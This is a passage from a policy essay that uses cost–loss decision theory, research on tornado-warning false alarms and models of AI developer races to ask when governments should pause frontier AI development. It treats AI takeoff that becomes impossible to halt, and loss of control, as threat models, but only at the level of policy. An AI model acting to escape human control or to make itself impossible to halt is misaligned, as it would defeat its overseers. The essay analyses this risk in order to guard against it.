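Here p′ is the chance that Friday's forecast will justify cancelling, and p̂ is the chance that the weather will be bad even though the forecast did not justify cancelling. The organiser therefore needs to know both the current forecast and how much it is likely to change.

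In the AI example, p′ is 17 percent and p̂ is 2.4 percent. A pause prevents only half of the loss, so eL replaces L. With both costs equal to 1, the formula compares 1 for pausing now with 0.57 for waiting, a difference of 0.43, as before.

The event organiser can always cancel on Friday, so the only reason to cancel on Thursday is that it is cheaper. If the two costs are equal, the organiser should always wait. A government that waits, however, may find that a pause no longer works. Including this risk in the formula has the same effect as raising the cost of a late pause. When x is 27 percent, the effective cost rises from 1 to 3.5.

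Weather forecasters can estimate p′ and p̂ from their past errors. If the errors are normally distributed and the forecasts are well calibrated, the variance of the change between two forecasts equals the earlier forecast's error variance minus the later one's. Jewson and colleagues used temperature forecasts for Stockholm whose errors had standard deviations of 4.21 degrees for the earlier forecast and 3.79 for the later one, so the change had a standard deviation of about 1.8 degrees.

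They tested their rule on 2,760 summer days against three simpler strategies: always deciding on the early forecast, always waiting for the later one, and applying the simple cost–loss rule to each forecast in turn. The new rule did best for most combinations of costs. Using the simple rule twice sometimes did slightly better, perhaps by chance, but only when cancelling late cost at least half of the loss. On 10,000 simulated cases that satisfied all the assumptions, no simpler strategy beat the new rule.

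Using the simple rule twice means pausing as soon as p exceeds C/(eL). The weather results suggest this is often a reasonable approximation but can lead to acting too soon when a much better forecast is about to arrive. They can't show how large the error would be for AI, because nobody has a series of past takeoff forecasts from which to calculate p′ and p̂.

Evaluators could help governments estimate how far the next report might move their credence in takeoff by predicting their own results. Before an audit, METR or a government institute could publish the probabilities that its estimate of acceleration will exceed 1.5, 2 and 3. After several audits, others could check whether these predictions were accurate. Even if they were, the next report could still be wrong about takeoff.

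Even without a record, the average of the credences someone might hold after the audit, weighted by probability, must equal their credence today. In the example, a 17 percent chance of moving to 47 percent and an 83 percent chance of moving to 2.4 percent average out to 10 percent. Someone who says their credence is 10 percent but expects the next report to raise it should already have a higher credence.

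As in Kaivanto's cases for acting at once, there is no reason to wait for a report that can't change the decision, such as one that could only move the credence from 10 percent to 7 or 13 percent. A government that keeps waiting for one more report should therefore say which result would persuade it not to pause.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The two-period example takes the audit's arrival as given. Economic models of dangerous technology treat the source of the evidence in more detail, and their conclusions differ depending on that source.

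Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time. Many sectors can adopt the technology, which raises productivity but may cause harm through misuse. Companies don't bear all the harm they cause, so they adopt it too quickly. The best adoption path is gradual and usually convex, meaning adoption starts slowly and speeds up.

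The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. In that case, faster growth increases the potential harm along with the benefits. A uniform rule for all sectors helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy may combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

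Joshua Gans, a different economist from Gan, modeled the opposite case in a 2025 article, where regulators discover harms by watching people use AI. Learning by doing generally favors faster adoption, because regulators find problems sooner and can respond. The argument is stronger if society can reverse adoption after discovering a problem, so it is much weaker for takeoff, where the harm discovered might be an irreversible loss of control.

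Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a technology is either good or dangerous, and a company chooses how far to scale it up in each period. Both the passage of time and further scaling can reveal whether the technology is dangerous, but scaling is irreversible. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

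They find that the best regulation is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given only what it currently knows, and bans the company from going further. It does not tax or penalise anything below that limit. As evidence arrives, the regulator changes how quickly the limit rises, and a pause is a period when it does not rise.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. If the company has no private information, the regulator can do no better than follow its own preferred path. If the company goes more slowly than the limit, it must have learned something discouraging or want to keep its options open. Since society is more cautious than the company, going slowly benefits society too.

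In a version with a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is also the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to abandon it later. A softer rule may be much worse. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows that without a hard limit, there is no bound on how bad the worst outcome can be.

The theorem doesn't specify the level of the limit or how to enforce it. It also assumes that the technology advances only when the company decides to scale it up. A takeoff that its developers could no longer stop would violate that assumption, so the regulator would need to set the limit well below any level at which this might happen. But Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the result still holds if people can make a dangerous technology safe over time, for example through safety research.

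Koh and Sanguanmoo regard the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because further scaling caused no significant harm and taught people a great deal. This experience is some evidence for learning by doing, which works best when the first failures are small enough to survive. The same experience is weaker evidence about the next stage, because people would also see a series of safe steps before the first dangerous one.

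### Paying for the ability to pause

Waiting preserves the option to pause only if the means to pause exist. Quartz reports that Jack Clark and Marina Favaro called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" in Anthropic's June 2026 essay. Clark told CNN that the industry was like a car with a gas pedal but no brake. In the essay, he and Favaro also warned that a pause would be hard to verify because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

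Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to AI regulation in general. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now while hiring experts, gaining access to company information and creating flexible legal powers. Their argument assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and that institutions take years to build. If governments wait until the danger is unmistakable, they may not have time to respond well.

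Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on this preparation. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing could still easily be worth the money, because the stakes are so high. They worry much more about slowing innovation than about spending, and they prefer spending taxpayers' money to restricting companies.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a more detailed plan in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace AI research. The 23 recommendations include more disclosure by companies, tighter controls on chip exports, and talks with China about risk guidelines and verification. Fist, Khan and colleagues chose measures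 that would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research never became dangerous.

One recommendation is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. If a one-year pause costs 8.5 percent of world output, or about $10 trillion, this budget is less than a hundred-thousandth of C. In the two-period example, being able to pause now reduces the expected expense by 1 unit, or $10 trillion. One year's budget would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of having a workable pause by a thousandth of a percentage point.

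Verification needs better technology and more people, as well as money. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the plan, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that no technology for verifying how countries use AI chips is mature and that barely 50 people worldwide work on it. They propose that companies, philanthropists and government form a consortium to build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. Without better verification, they warn, pacing could mean a complete pause, because governments couldn't check compliance with narrower limits.

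Preparation also makes a pause more effective by reducing the time needed to organise one. Suppose again that 5 percent of takeoffs become impossible to halt each month. If a pause takes a year to organise, 46 percent of takeoffs will be impossible to halt by the time it starts. Deciding to pause today then has an expected expense of 3.9, only slightly lower than the 4.0 for never pausing. If preparation cuts the delay to one month, the expected expense falls to 3.1.

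Preparation can also replace action. Officials can point to the institute they are funding as proof that they take the danger seriously, then decide after each alarm that it needs more time. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may no longer be enough if dire risks begin to appear. They also argue that people who want stricter rules can support preparation and still campaign for them. This is true of money, but political attention is harder to share, and Winter and Bullock also want governments to devote almost unlimited political capital to preparation.

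In the two-period example, the value of waiting depends heavily on whether the government would act on an alarm. Waiting has an expected expense of 2.57 if the government pauses whenever the audit raises an alarm, and 4.0 if it never pauses. Even if takeoff is certain to remain stoppable during the wait, waiting is better than pausing now only if the government has at least a 70 percent chance of acting on an alarm. If there is a 10 percent chance that takeoff becomes impossible to halt in the meantime, the required chance rises to 79 percent.

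The chance may not be that high. Quartz notes that Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise to stop development if conditions became dangerous, and that the company attributed this to a political climate that favored competitiveness over precaution. A government would face similar pressure after an alarm. Fist and colleagues propose that officials set risk thresholds in advance, but crossing one would only lead them to consider moving resources away from automated AI research. Action after an alarm would be more likely if a law started a pause automatically unless the legislature voted to stop it. But a false alarm would then do more harm, because the government would have less chance to reconsider.

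## False alarms and the credibility of later warnings

A mistaken pause could also make people less willing to act on the next warning. C doesn't include this harm because it covers only what the world loses from the pause itself. The credibility cost, K, is the expected loss from people ignoring a later warning because an earlier one was wrong.

### The threshold with a credibility cost

| | Takeoff has begun | Takeoff has not begun |
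|---|---|---|
| Pause | C | C + K |
| No pause | L | 0 |

The regret of a false alarm is now C + K, and the regret of a miss is still L − C. The threshold is the regret of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two regrets:

p* = (C + K)/(L + K).

If a pause costs C = 1 and takeoff without a pause causes a loss of L = 20, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of takeoff exceeds 5 percent. That threshold rises to 2/21, or 9.5 percent, if a false alarm also has a credibility cost of K = 1. If a pause prevents only half the loss (e = 0.5), eL replaces L, and adding the same credibility cost raises the threshold from 10 to 18 percent.

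K is the fall in the chance that people heed the next warning, multiplied by the net saving from heeding it. Suppose the next warning comes when the credence in takeoff is 50 percent. A pause then would prevent an expected loss of 10 and cost 1, a net saving of 9. If a false alarm today makes people 11 percentage points less likely to heed that warning, K is about 1.

| Fall in the chance of heeding the next warning | K | Threshold today |
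|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 5% |
| 5 points | 0.45 | 7.1% |
| 11 points | 1 | 9.5% |
| 25 points | 2.25 | 15% |
| 50 points | 4.5 | 22% |
| 100 points | 9 | 34% |

K is smaller if there may never be another warning, or if the next one will be weak. Heeding a warning with a credence of 6 percent saves only 0.2 on average, so little is lost if people ignore it. Credibility is worth protecting mainly when much better evidence is likely to arrive later.

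The same condition favors waiting. In the earlier audit example, waiting is acceptable if the chance that takeoff becomes impossible to halt during the wait is at most 27 percent. Adding a K of 1 to each false alarm raises that limit to about 78 percent, because the audit would prevent nine out of ten false alarms.

There is also a limit to how far K can raise the threshold. K is largest when a false alarm destroys all credibility just before a takeoff that everyone would otherwise have recognised. It then equals L − C, and the threshold is L/(2L − C), or 51 percent in the example. When L is much larger than C, protecting credibility can't justify requiring much more than an even chance of takeoff.

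When L is enormous, K keeps the threshold from falling to almost zero, because K grows with L. If a false alarm makes people 10 points less likely to heed a later warning issued at 50 percent credence in takeoff, K is about 5 percent of L. The threshold then can't fall below 4.8 percent, even for someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives, because missing a later takeoff would be as great a loss as missing one now.

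### The boy who cried wolf

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, add people's reactions to false alarms to the meteorologists' cost–loss model. They first put dollar figures on the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour of work worth $10 when they run to help, an alarm costs them $60. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The cost–loss ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Up to 90 percent of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

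The model uses the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no event follows. (The false-alarm rate in signal detection theory is instead a share of uneventful occasions.) A forecaster who warns only at high probabilities has a low false-alarm ratio, so more people comply. If t is the probability above which the forecaster warns, the share who comply is

compliance = t^λ,

where λ measures intolerance of false alarms. When λ is 0, everyone always complies. When λ is 1, a forecaster who warns at 60 percent gets 60 percent compliance. Those who comply pay C, and those who don't face the full expected loss, pL.

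In the simplest version, λ is 1 and every forecast probability between 0 and 1 is equally common. With c standing for C/L, the best warning threshold is

t* = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)]/3.

If protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the threshold is 58 percent, whereas the simple rule would put it close to zero. The next table applies the model to the villagers, whose c is 0.1.

| Policy | Expected cost, as a share of L |
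|---|---|
| Warn above 10%, everyone complies | 0.10 |
| Warn above 59%, intolerant villagers | 0.33 |
| Warn above 10%, intolerant villagers | 0.46 |
| Never warn | 0.50 |

When villagers are intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts the expected cost by more than a quarter. But the cost is still more than three times what it would be if they complied with every warning, so persuading them to tolerate false alarms would help far more than issuing fewer of them.

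Roulston and Smith then vary how intolerant people are of false alarms and how rare confident forecasts are. Adjusting the threshold helps most when people are only slightly intolerant and confident forecasts are common. With a cost–loss ratio of 0.01 and a λ of about 0.2, the best threshold is 30 percent, and using it instead of 1 percent cuts the expected cost by more than half. When people are very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, the reduction is below 5 percent, because these people act only on near-certain warnings.

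Confident warnings of takeoff will probably be rare. Roulston and Smith's results suggest that holding back weaker warnings would achieve little if the public and governments are very intolerant of false alarms. Holding them back makes more sense if people would forgive some false alarms but not many.

The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high under the simple rule, though imperfect compliance might justify it. Roulston and Smith, like Gringorten, would still rather have forecasters publish the probability than guess how intolerant their audience is of false alarms. They call the relationship between false alarms and compliance "poorly understood". People copy their neighbors, and they may remember only recent alarms, which would make the best threshold change over time.

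### Evidence from tornado warnings

Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) reports laboratory experiments on the "false alarm effect", the loss of credibility that follows a false alarm. They examined how the effect depends on the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and whether people can protect themselves, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restores credibility. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about their warnings, because transparency can reduce scepticism.

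Tornado warnings allow a test outside the laboratory because about three in four American warnings are false alarms, and the ratio varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, holding other factors constant. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, they found 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries.

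Longer notice of a tornado affected casualties about as much as false alarms did. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. We would expect this near the best threshold for issuing warnings, where a small change in either direction makes little difference.

The casualty comparison is indirect evidence because it doesn't measure whether anyone took shelter. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people directly, interviewing 804 by telephone after 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks. In counties where the false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower. If 80 percent of people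 would otherwise have acted, that reduction would lower the share to about 77 percent.

The same people had little idea how often their warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although the true ratio was above 50 percent in most of the areas. After controlling for other factors, the true ratio didn't predict their ratings, and their ratings didn't predict whether they took action. If they hadn't noticed the false alarms, the alarms probably didn't make them complacent.

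Some other difference between the counties may explain the result. The false-alarm ratio varied only between counties, and the interviews covered just 17 of them, so the effective sample for this question is much smaller than 804. Only 11 percent of the households sampled completed an interview. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in a larger sample. They ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 and had 4,049 respondents in 12 southeastern states after data cleaning. Respondents put their local false-alarm ratio at 39 percent on average, while the true average was about 87 percent. The perceived and true ratios were again uncorrelated, and this time the true ratio didn't predict whether people had acted on a warning.

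The larger study did not find an effect, and its 95 percent confidence intervals imply that a false-alarm ratio 10 points higher reduces the odds of acting by at most about 6 percent, a third of the reduction in Trainor's study. The two results conflict, though Lim's respondents had to recall what they did after tornadoes that may have happened long before.

People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but people who take shelter may be more likely to remember that no tornado came. After a false alarm, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 44 percent said they would be more critical of them. Some must have agreed with both statements, so stated intentions are a poor guide to behavior.

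### Warnings with a probability attached

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the remedy that Roulston and Smith had modeled. In a computer game, students managed a road-salting company over 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the simple threshold was 20 percent. A computer program advised each student to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold, which was 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent depending on the student's group.

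With the 10 percent threshold, 38 of 56 recommendations to salt (68 percent) were false alarms, compared with 29 of 45 (64 percent) with the 20 percent threshold. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that students in the 10 percent group trusted the warnings less and were less likely to follow the advice, a moderate cry-wolf effect.

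In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, lowering the false-alarm ratio slightly from 64 percent didn't significantly improve compliance or decisions, and setting the warning threshold very high made decisions worse. Telling students the probability of freezing along with the advice improved both compliance and decisions. The experiment therefore supports Roulston and Smith's preference for publishing probabilities more than it supports raising the threshold. However, the students were playing for small prizes and had no reason to suspect the motives of the program advising them, while a government might have reason to suspect the motives of whoever warns it.

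### Why the findings conflict

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and Lim asked what people had done, and LeClerc and Joslyn observed decisions in a game. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, used a large regional survey to ask how people would respond to a hypothetical warning. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves. How accurate people thought the system was depended partly on its actual record and partly on their own knowledge and background.

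Trust may also affect how many false alarms people perceive. In Trainor's interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters perceived fewer, so researchers can't easily tell from a one-time survey whether false alarms reduce trust or whether distrust makes people remember more false alarms. A laboratory experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the false-alarm ratio.

People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. When Trainor's team asked for a definition, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given, and some mentioned lies. These two kinds of false alarm could damage trust to very different degrees, but they count equally in the official ratio.

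Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can modestly reduce compliance, by an amount that depends on the circumstances. They do not support the assumption that one mistaken warning would destroy all credibility.

Ripberger and colleagues found that missed events damage trust, as false alarms do. An agency that avoids one kind of error usually makes more of the other. After a terrible tornado season in 2011, American forecasters focused on reducing false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the false-alarm ratio fell from 73 percent that year to 70 percent in 2015, but forecasters detected fewer storms.

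If a miss has a credibility cost of M, the threshold for pausing becomes (C + K)/(L + K + M). When K and M both equal 1, including M lowers the threshold from 9.5 to 9.1 percent. M makes little difference because the loss from a missed takeoff is already so large, and after a catastrophe there might be no later warnings for the lost credibility to affect. M matters more for smaller dangers. An institute that failed to warn of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, might have less influence when it later warned of takeoff.

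### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the best-known request for an AI pause, an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Developers have since trained far more capable models without a catastrophe.

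Koh and Sanguanmoo call the letter premature in hindsight, but it was not a false alarm in the cost–loss table's sense, because nobody paused and so nobody incurred C. The letter also gave no probability of catastrophe and didn't claim that takeoff had begun, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that its warning was wrong. Someone who gave the next generation of models a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would have expected none 19 times out of 20.

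A warning that nobody heeds can still cost credibility, which makes the decision to warn different from the decision to pause. If g is the chance that people heed a warning, issuing it is worthwhile when

p > (gC + K)/(gL + K).

With C = 1, L = 20 and K = 1, the threshold is 9.5 percent for someone who is certain to be heeded and 24 percent for someone with a 20 percent chance of being heeded. The second person risks the same loss of credibility for a fifth of the expected benefit. Groups with little influence may therefore have reason to warn less often than governments should pause. But this reasoning assumes that listeners hear only "pause now". A group that instead publishes a probability of 10 percent has not made a mistake if takeoff turns out not to have begun.

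Nobody has measured whether the 2023 letter made people less willing to listen to later warnings. More than 1,300 AI company employees still signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, which suggests that any damage was limited, at least among people who follow the field closely. But that letter might have had more support if nobody had asked for a pause in 2023.

### Warnings as marketing

When Anthropic argued in June 2026 for the option of a coordinated pause, critics focused more on its motives than on earlier false alarms. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on June 1, three days before it published its essay. On June 9 it released two new models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back cheaper open-source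 rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

This suspicion reduces the likelihood ratio of the warning itself. It isn't part of K, because it doesn't depend on any earlier mistake. Suppose people believe a company would be 90 percent likely to issue a warning if takeoff had begun and 60 percent likely if it hadn't, because warnings attract investors either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the warning should raise a credence of 10 percent only to 14 percent.

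A company can make its warning more informative by making a sacrifice it would be unlikely to make if it didn't believe the danger was real. If it would halt its own research with a probability of 50 percent after takeoff and 5 percent otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a halt should raise a 10 percent credence in takeoff to 53 percent. Fudan University describes Anthropic's willingness to join a pause as vague and sees the June releases as inconsistent with its message. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve much less, but a warning without a halt requires little sacrifice, so outsiders have to judge it mainly by the accompanying evidence.

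A company's commercial motive doesn't make its evidence false. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objected to the evidence itself, arguing that faster programming under human supervision is very different from autonomous self-improvement. Independent audits can help settle that question, but they can do little about suspicion of the company's motives beyond making people less reliant on its word.

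### When a successful pause looks like a false alarm

Tornado warnings are frequent, and within about an hour everyone can see whether a tornado came. Residents and forecasters can learn from hundreds of them. There may be only a few serious warnings of takeoff, so each could affect trust much more than another false tornado warning does. Takeoff warnings would also come from companies, charities and governments, and a mistake by one could make people doubt the others.

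Unlike taking shelter from a tornado, pausing AI may prevent the disaster itself. If it does, people may conclude that the warning was a false alarm. After programmers spent years repairing old software to fix the Year 2000 bug, few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the danger had been a myth. Critics could at least point to countries that had spent much less and also had few failures, but a worldwide AI pause would leave no country for comparison.

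If people can't tell a justified pause from a mistaken one, pausing damages credibility whether or not takeoff had begun. K then belongs in both cells of the top row of the table, and the threshold becomes (C + K)/L. This raises the threshold only slightly when K = 1, from 9.5 to 10 percent, but from 34 to 50 percent when K = 9. Credibility could even be worth more after a justified pause, because the danger would still be there when the pause expired and somebody would have to argue for extending it.

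A year without a catastrophe during a pause is almost no evidence that the pause was unnecessary. Suppose the credence in takeoff is 20 percent, q is 10 percent, the pause prevents half of the danger, and all of the danger falls within that year. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is then 95 percent if takeoff had begun and 100 percent if it hadn't, so the credence should fall only from 20 to 19 percent. Without a pause, it should still fall only to 18 percent.

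Evidence about acceleration would be more useful. During the pause, investigators could examine company records from the preceding months to find out how much AI had been speeding up research. The restart would provide another test, since a takeoff that had begun should resume. But chips that accumulated during the pause would also speed up progress, so investigators would have to allow for them or hold computing power at its pre-pause level for a while.

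A government could also announce before the pause that it sees, for example, a 20 percent chance that takeoff has begun, and explain why that is enough to justify pausing. People would then know in advance that the pause will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Many of Trainor's respondents already distinguished a reasonable warning from an unjustified one. A single forecast of 20 percent can't be checked, though, so the public would have to judge the forecasters on other predictions, such as what the next audit will find.

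## Why developers, governments and the public have different thresholds

The thresholds calculated so far are for an imaginary decision maker who counts everyone's costs and losses. Real developers, governments and voters each bear only some of those costs and losses, so they can agree that there is a 10 percent chance that takeoff has begun and still disagree about whether to pause.

### Private and social thresholds

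For a single actor, the threshold is

p* = own cost/(e × own loss).

An actor that bears half of society's cost and 1 percent of its loss has a threshold 50 times as high as society's.

The table compares a one-year pause for society and for a hypothetical firm, with q at 10 percent. Society's cost is the middle estimate, 8.5 percent of a year's world output, and a catastrophe would destroy 100 years of output. The firm is worth $1 trillion, and its shareholders would lose all of it in a catastrophe. The protected share, e, is 0.47 if every developer pauses and 0.05 if the firm pauses alone.

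| Decision maker | Cost of the pause | Expected loss prevented if takeoff has begun | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, all developers pause | $10 trillion | $560 trillion | 1.8% |
| Firm, all developers pause | $10 billion | $47 billion | 21% |
| Firm, pausing alone | $100 billion | $5 billion | never |

At a 10 percent credence in takeoff, society should pause, but the firm would oppose even a common pause. At 30 percent, the firm would support a common pause but still refuse to pause alone. Pausing alone would cost it ten times as much as a common pause because customers would leave for rivals. The firm's shareholders would bear all of that loss, while for society most of it would be a transfer between firms.

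These figures count only changes in the firm's share price, but the people who run it would also die in a catastrophe. An employee who holds $10 million in shares and values their own life at $10 million would lose $20 million in a catastrophe. If a common pause cut the share price by 1 percent, it would cost them $100,000 and prevent an expected loss of $940,000, so their threshold would be 11 percent instead of 21 percent. The threshold would be lower still if they also valued other people's lives.

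Legal liability can also bring a firm's threshold closer to society's, by making it pay for harm to others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that AI legislation should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough. A trillion-dollar firm could pay for $100 billion of damage but not for the loss of 100 years of world output, and nobody would be left to sue it after human extinction.

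### Leaders that gain from a common rule

Some firms would profit from a pause. If a pause that applied to every firm delayed $10 billion of a leading firm's profits but protected a lead worth $15 billion, the leading firm would want the pause even if it were certain that takeoff had not begun. A firm about to overtake the leader would have reason to oppose the pause.

Critics have long suspected this motive, and some of them warn that government intervention would mainly protect established AI companies. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita gives a less cynical explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Since a firm could make the same public statement for either reason, a leader's support for a common rule is weak evidence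 of how likely it thinks takeoff is. Support from a firm that would lose ground under the rule is stronger evidence.

A developer that is behind its competitors may need much stronger evidence before it agrees to pause. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round, so their decisions didn't depend on their attitude to risk alone.

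### Age and health

Delay is most dangerous for people who are likely to die soon. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The next table gives thresholds for people who count only their own survival. It assumes, as in the high estimate of C, that cures would eventually prevent every death and that a one-year pause would delay them by a year. It also assumes that everyone who lives to see the cures can expect an equally long life. The death rates are round numbers close to American rates for the three ages.

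| Person | Chance of dying in a year | Threshold if the pause removes 4.7 points of risk | Threshold if it removes 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Aged 50 | 0.5% | 11% | 1.4% |
| Aged 80 | 5% | never | 14% |
| Gravely ill | 50% | never | never |

An 80-year-old's threshold is 50 times a 20-year-old's. If the delayed cures would prevent only a tenth of deaths, every threshold is a tenth as high, and the 80-year-old would accept a pause for the smaller reduction in risk at a credence of 11 percent. Many old people also care more about their grandchildren's survival than their own, which could lower their thresholds much further.

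### Why rivals race

The firm in the first table takes its rivals' behavior as given. Economists and philosophers have built models in which each developer's choice depends on what the others do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

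If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount improves its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. These effects balance when the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(n × enmity),

or zero if that is negative. With μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity reduces those figures to 0 and 60 percent.

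If each team learns its own capability, the risks at maximum enmity rise to 67 and 83 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and disaster becomes more likely. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though building AGI (AI that matches people across most tasks) has a negative expected value for them.

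A firm can rationally join a race that it would prefer nobody ran, because staying out doesn't protect it from a catastrophe. Suppose a firm would lose 200 in a catastrophe and gain 100 by winning. If it stays out, there is a 35 percent chance that its rivals cause a catastrophe, so its expected loss is 70. If it joins, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 40 percent, but the firm has a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then 80 − 20, or 60, so joining is better than staying out.

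Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may rush to deploy AI to gain a first-mover advantage, or may wait too long because they want to learn from a rival's experiments. Waiting too long is more plausible for a new product than for research that a rival keeps secret.

### How much danger firms will tolerate

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a hazard that could end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

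If both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows, it loses (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. These two losses divide the possible hazards into three ranges. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the losses are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard from racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both pace |
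| Above 1 | Both pace, if they start level with safety knowledge |

In the middle range, a firm will pace if it trusts its rival to do the same, and otherwise it will race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a hazard of 0.9 and a rival that always races will race immediately, even though waiting for the rival would leave it only 1.5 percent worse off. A firm's estimate of the hazard should rise with its credence in takeoff, so a firm that distrusts its rival needs a higher credence before it slows down.

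Journalists and analysts often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the label, since in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of hazard, defecting isn't always better, so reassurance might be enough to stop the race. If the hazard is lower, only an outside authority could stop it.

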